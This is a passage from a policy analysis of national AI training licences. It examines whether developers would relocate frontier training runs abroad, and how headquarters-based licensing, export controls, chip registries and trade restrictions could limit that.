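Suppose a developer starts two training runs a year on 100,000 chips, and each run waits three months for review. At the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour, idle chips cost about $218 million a month, so waiting costs 2 × 3 × $218 million, or $1.31 billion a year. If using the chips for other work recovers 70% of that, waiting costs $0.39 billion. Suppose also that renting the same chips abroad costs 20% more, which adds $0.53 billion a year, and that members are 25% likely to shut a developer that moves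 out of their markets. A large developer earns $10 billion a year in profit in those markets, and a second developer earns $0.5 billion. The 20% premium, the 25% chance and the profits are invented.

| | Large developer | Developer with few sales in member countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of training abroad (K) | $0.53 billion | $0.53 billion |
| Expected loss in member countries (E) | $2.50 billion | $0.13 billion |
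| Total cost of moving | $3.03 billion | $0.65 billion |
| If chips sit idle, waiting costs $1.31 billion | Stays | Moves |
| If other work recovers 70%, waiting costs $0.39 billion | Stays | Stays |

The large developer would move if a month's delay cost it more than about $0.5 billion, which could happen if it was losing customers to a rival as well as leaving chips idle. A six-week review would raise that threshold to about $1.1 billion, while weak enforcement would lower it. With its chips idle, the developer would move if the chance of losing its markets in member countries fell below about 8%.

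Larger runs also make moving more attractive, because the cost of waiting grows with the number of chips but the value of the members' markets doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If the large developer used 500,000 chips for each run, waiting with idle chips would cost $6.6 billion a year and moving would cost $5.1 billion, so even this developer would leave. If other work on the chips recovered 70% of the $6.6 billion, waiting would cost $2.0 billion and the developer would stay.

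### What developers have done in Europe

The best data on how AI companies respond to regulation concern where they release models, not where they train them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

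That makes 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets. The researchers used public sources and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Nine others had different main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Even with a short review period, a training licence could deter developers in the same way if the regulator was slow to publish guidance.

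GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delay. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reported this result. But the act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and regulators couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. We therefore don't yet know how companies behave when regulators can punish them under the act.

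The study provides no evidence on whether any company moved its training. Meta can withhold a model from France without moving any chips. A release rule also gives developers little reason to train elsewhere, because the same rule applies to the finished model wherever it was trained. A training licence would give them a reason to move if it covered only runs on members' territory.

The study does help estimate E, the loss a developer expects from giving up a market. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, so companies will sometimes forgo European customers temporarily. They seldom did so with their best models. The model that led Epoch AI's capability index was never delayed in the UK and was delayed only once in the EU, where the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although software developers there could use the model from the first day. Delays also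 became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. A market as large as Europe's seems to give regulators considerable leverage over developers that sell to the public.

### Clinical trials and polluting factories

Drug companies can choose where to ask permission for a trial. Between 2013 and 2023, the European Economic Area's share of the world's new clinical trials fell from 18% to 9%, while China's rose from 8% to 29%. These figures, in which the European Economic Area is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, come from IQVIA's *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (2024), a report for the European drug industry's trade association. The European Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026) gives the same trend as the baseline for new legislation.

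The change in these shares probably doesn't mean that most of the trials moved from Europe to China. The number of new European trials fell by 18%, from 2,424 to 1,978, while the world total grew by 66%. Most of China's growth came from trials conducted only in China, and its later-stage trials often support applications to sell a drug there. IQVIA thinks easier rules and funding may have helped China attract first-stage trials and trials of cell and gene therapies. But it found that approval times weren't the main difference between Europe and the United States. Slow patient recruitment may be a bigger problem for Europe.

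Changes within Europe are more informative, because EU countries apply the same Clinical Trials Regulation. Spain adopted it promptly and now starts more trials than any other European country. Companies' investment in Spanish trials rose from €479 million in 2012 to €834 million in 2022. Belgium lost trials, and its main trial centres complained about slow approvals. Spain also has hospitals that work well with drug companies, so speed is only part of the explanation. But a sponsor can easily choose Spain over Belgium, and a developer could choose between members of an AI regime even more easily because it doesn't need patients. If each member ran its own licensing office, applications could become concentrated at the most lenient one.

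Research on polluting industries also finds that some production moves. The economist Rema Hanna studied American multinationals after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act. She found in 2010 that the tighter rules had led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Most of their production therefore stayed where it was. The firms had not favoured developing countries in particular.

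A single process can move abroad much faster if it is easy to relocate. In 2009, the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose markedly, and that the health of newborns worsened within two miles of Mexican recycling plants. Training is one part of an AI company's work that is easy to relocate. If a model trained abroad escaped or was stolen, members of the regime might suffer as much as if they had never required a licence.

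### Where a large run could go

Few places outside the United States could host the largest runs. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. American sites, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, have held the record. China's data centres are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the site's computing power at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

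The Horinger site, at seven per cent of the size of the largest site, is still big enough to train a powerful model. It can perform up to 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. At 35% of that rate, which is plausible, a run would pass the 10^26 operations in California's vetoed bill after three weeks and reach about 10^27 after seven months. The earlier example of a run of 4 × 10^27 operations would take more than two years. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then about 15 months from now a developer could get the same result with 10^27 operations. A developer with equally good algorithms but only this site would therefore be a little over a year behind.

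ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world's computing power, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or have smuggled in. That is more than OpenAI has, though many companies share it and use much of it to serve customers. Domestic production won't close the gap with the rest of the world soon, because Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

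Power is less of an obstacle than chips for a run of moderate size. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 100,000 H100s would need about 210 megawatts, and newer chips would need less. Staffing is the smallest obstacle, since the researchers can stay in their home country and the host country needs only technicians to keep the machines running.

An American developer is unlikely to move a run to China, where it would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets. Southeast Asia is a more realistic destination because Chinese developers have already trained models there. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in the region, and that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of a chip Nvidia had designed for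 China. Chinese companies typically leased data centres from non-Chinese owners, which was legal at the time. They could then bring the trained models home because American controls covered the chips and not the models, as a data-centre executive told Asia Times.

This is the closest case to AI training moving abroad in response to a government's rule, and it happened within months. But these companies moved to get better chips, which affect every run they do. A three-month wait might be a weaker reason to move. They also couldn't move everything. Chinese rules kept private data in the country, so a model customised with a local client's data still had to be trained there. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans, trained in China.

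### Licensing the developer wherever it trains

A member country could require any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there to get a licence for a large training run anywhere in the world. The company then couldn't avoid review by leasing chips in Malaysia.

The United States adopted this approach for chips on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will offer "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. The rule therefore greatly restricts the route that Alibaba and ByteDance used.

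The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Nvidia immediately stopped shipments to four of the five while it worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). But the rule exempts buyers with American headquarters, as long as the supplier reports the sale. An American developer that wanted to avoid a training licence at home could still equip a data centre in Malaysia. Congress could close this gap by exempting these buyers only if they get a training licence for any large run at the site.

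A weakness of licensing by headquarters is that headquarters can change. A group of researchers could leave an American company, start one in a non-member country with local investors, and rent chips there. An established developer would find it much harder to move because it has American shareholders, contracts and data centres, and its government could object to the sale of its technology. The rule would therefore bind the largest developers more effectively than a start-up founded by their former employees.

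### The controls on Fable and Mythos

The US government already has powers that apply to American developers abroad, and in June 2026 it used them on finished models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

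Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

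The legal basis was less secure than the speed suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers cited in the letter, one to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other to require licences when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used the second power to cover every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has often sent chip exporters private letters of this kind, but about particular customers.

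The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of online software in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly because it said the department had exceeded its authority.

That objection would be weaker against a run abroad. To train in Malaysia, an American developer would have to send its code there, and perhaps a partly trained model. Sending these looks much more like an ordinary export of technology than a customer's chat does. But the department would first have to show that the code or weights were controlled, and the November chip rule abolished the category the department had created for model weights. It could send another individual letter, though the Center for American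 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the president's order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licence for the "development" of models as well as their release.

Existing powers could probably stop an American developer from moving a particular run, at least until a court ruled. They would be a poor basis for a regular licensing system, since the letters are private and the law sets no deadline for review. They would also do little against a foreign developer that used its own technology, except by restricting its supply of chips.

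Using these powers often could even encourage developers to relocate. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's control over the two models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. A government that feared being cut off might welcome developers that wanted to train outside US control.

### Chips, markets and trade

Members could also discourage countries from staying outside by restricting trade with them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, leaving each national regulator to deal with the companies on its territory. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Members might have to adopt both restrictions to keep their own certificates.

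That last condition addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each country would rather leave enforcement to others. A country that kept trading with outsiders would risk becoming an outsider itself. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. The group would have more leverage if it included the largest markets and the main chip suppliers.

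Chips are the easiest input to control because so few companies make them, but some still get past export controls. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a server system with 72 of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, matched the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers and said it didn't know how this equipment had reached China, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that had appeared legitimate.

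Seventy-two chips are far too few for a frontier run, but the same Reuters story in AsiaOne also mentions Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million in AI equipment, much of it at the same data centre, and an alleged scheme to divert billions of dollars' worth of chips. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, so a scheme of that size could supply a serious training cluster if the chips ended up in one place. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry that gives each chip a unique identity and records its owner. Gigabyte did trace its servers by serial number, but about a year after shipping them, which is long enough for someone to complete a seven-month run.

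Cutting off chip sales also would not disable the chips already in a country. Those would keep working for years, although a country outside the regime would fall further behind as members bought newer ones.

**Market access** means only licensed models may be sold in member countries. Members could enforce this rule fairly well against a company that sells access through its own servers, because they could fine it, block its payments and bar their own cloud companies from hosting the model. The rule would work less well against a developer that gives its weights away, since people in member countries could download them and the developer would have no sales there to lose. The rule also wouldn't deter a company that used its model privately, for instance to trade shares or design drugs.

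Goods made with the help of AI are even harder to police, because a customs officer can't tell whether an unlicensed model helped design a car or wrote the software in a washing machine. Importers could certify their supply chains, but a supplier that had used such a model would have a strong incentive not to disclose it.

The same distinction arose under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The treaty also required them to consider banning imports of goods that were made with the chemicals but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993, they decided this wasn't feasible, because nothing in the finished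 product would show how it was made.

Every country eventually joined the protocol. The trade limits probably helped, since a country that stayed out lost customers and supplies. But chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to them. An AI regime could imitate those payments by giving members cheap access to licensed models. But it has no substitute to offer a developer that wants to train a more capable model than the regulator allows.

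### A government that stays out to gain a lead

These penalties are suited to deterring a country that wants to host data centres for the money. If Malaysia stayed outside to attract foreign developers, it would lose most of the benefit once members stopped buying the resulting models or supplying the chips. A government that stayed out to overtake the members might accept those losses in return for a military advantage. It could also compensate its developers for lost sales, which would bring E close to zero for them. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme and expect arms control to be slower and harder.

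The more the licence slows everyone else, the more such a government gains. Suppose it is nine months behind, the middle of Amodei's range for Chinese models, and each leading developer in the member countries makes two runs a year, with a three-month review before each. If progress stopped completely during reviews, members would lose six months a year and their lead would be gone in 18 months. But the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays progress by only two to three days, about 6% of the postponement's length. At that rate, members would lose about 11 days a year to the two reviews, and their lead would last about 25 years. Repeated reviews of every developer could easily slow progress more than that one-off postponement, but even at five times the rate, the lead would last about five years.

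A short review therefore gives a rival government little reason to stay out of the agreement, and members could keep the review without serious loss even if the rival did. During a halt of several years, however, a rival outside the agreement could catch up in the first year and lead from then on, and lost export sales would be unlikely to outweigh that advantage. Advocates of a long halt need the rival to join, which is why the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted depends on both the United States and China.

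Members' best remaining tool against a government that refuses to join is restricting its supply of chips. Members' own security matters too, because a rival that stole a finished model wouldn't need the chips to train it. The security check in a licence review could therefore protect more of the members' lead than they lose by waiting for the review.

Members could also agree in advance to shorten their reviews if an outsider came close to catching up. They would need a reliable way to measure the outsider's progress, or any developer tired of waiting could claim that a rival was about to overtake. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly by studying cooling equipment in satellite images, so a government would struggle to hide a very large data centre. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk also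 argues that the United States can't know how China uses rented computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.
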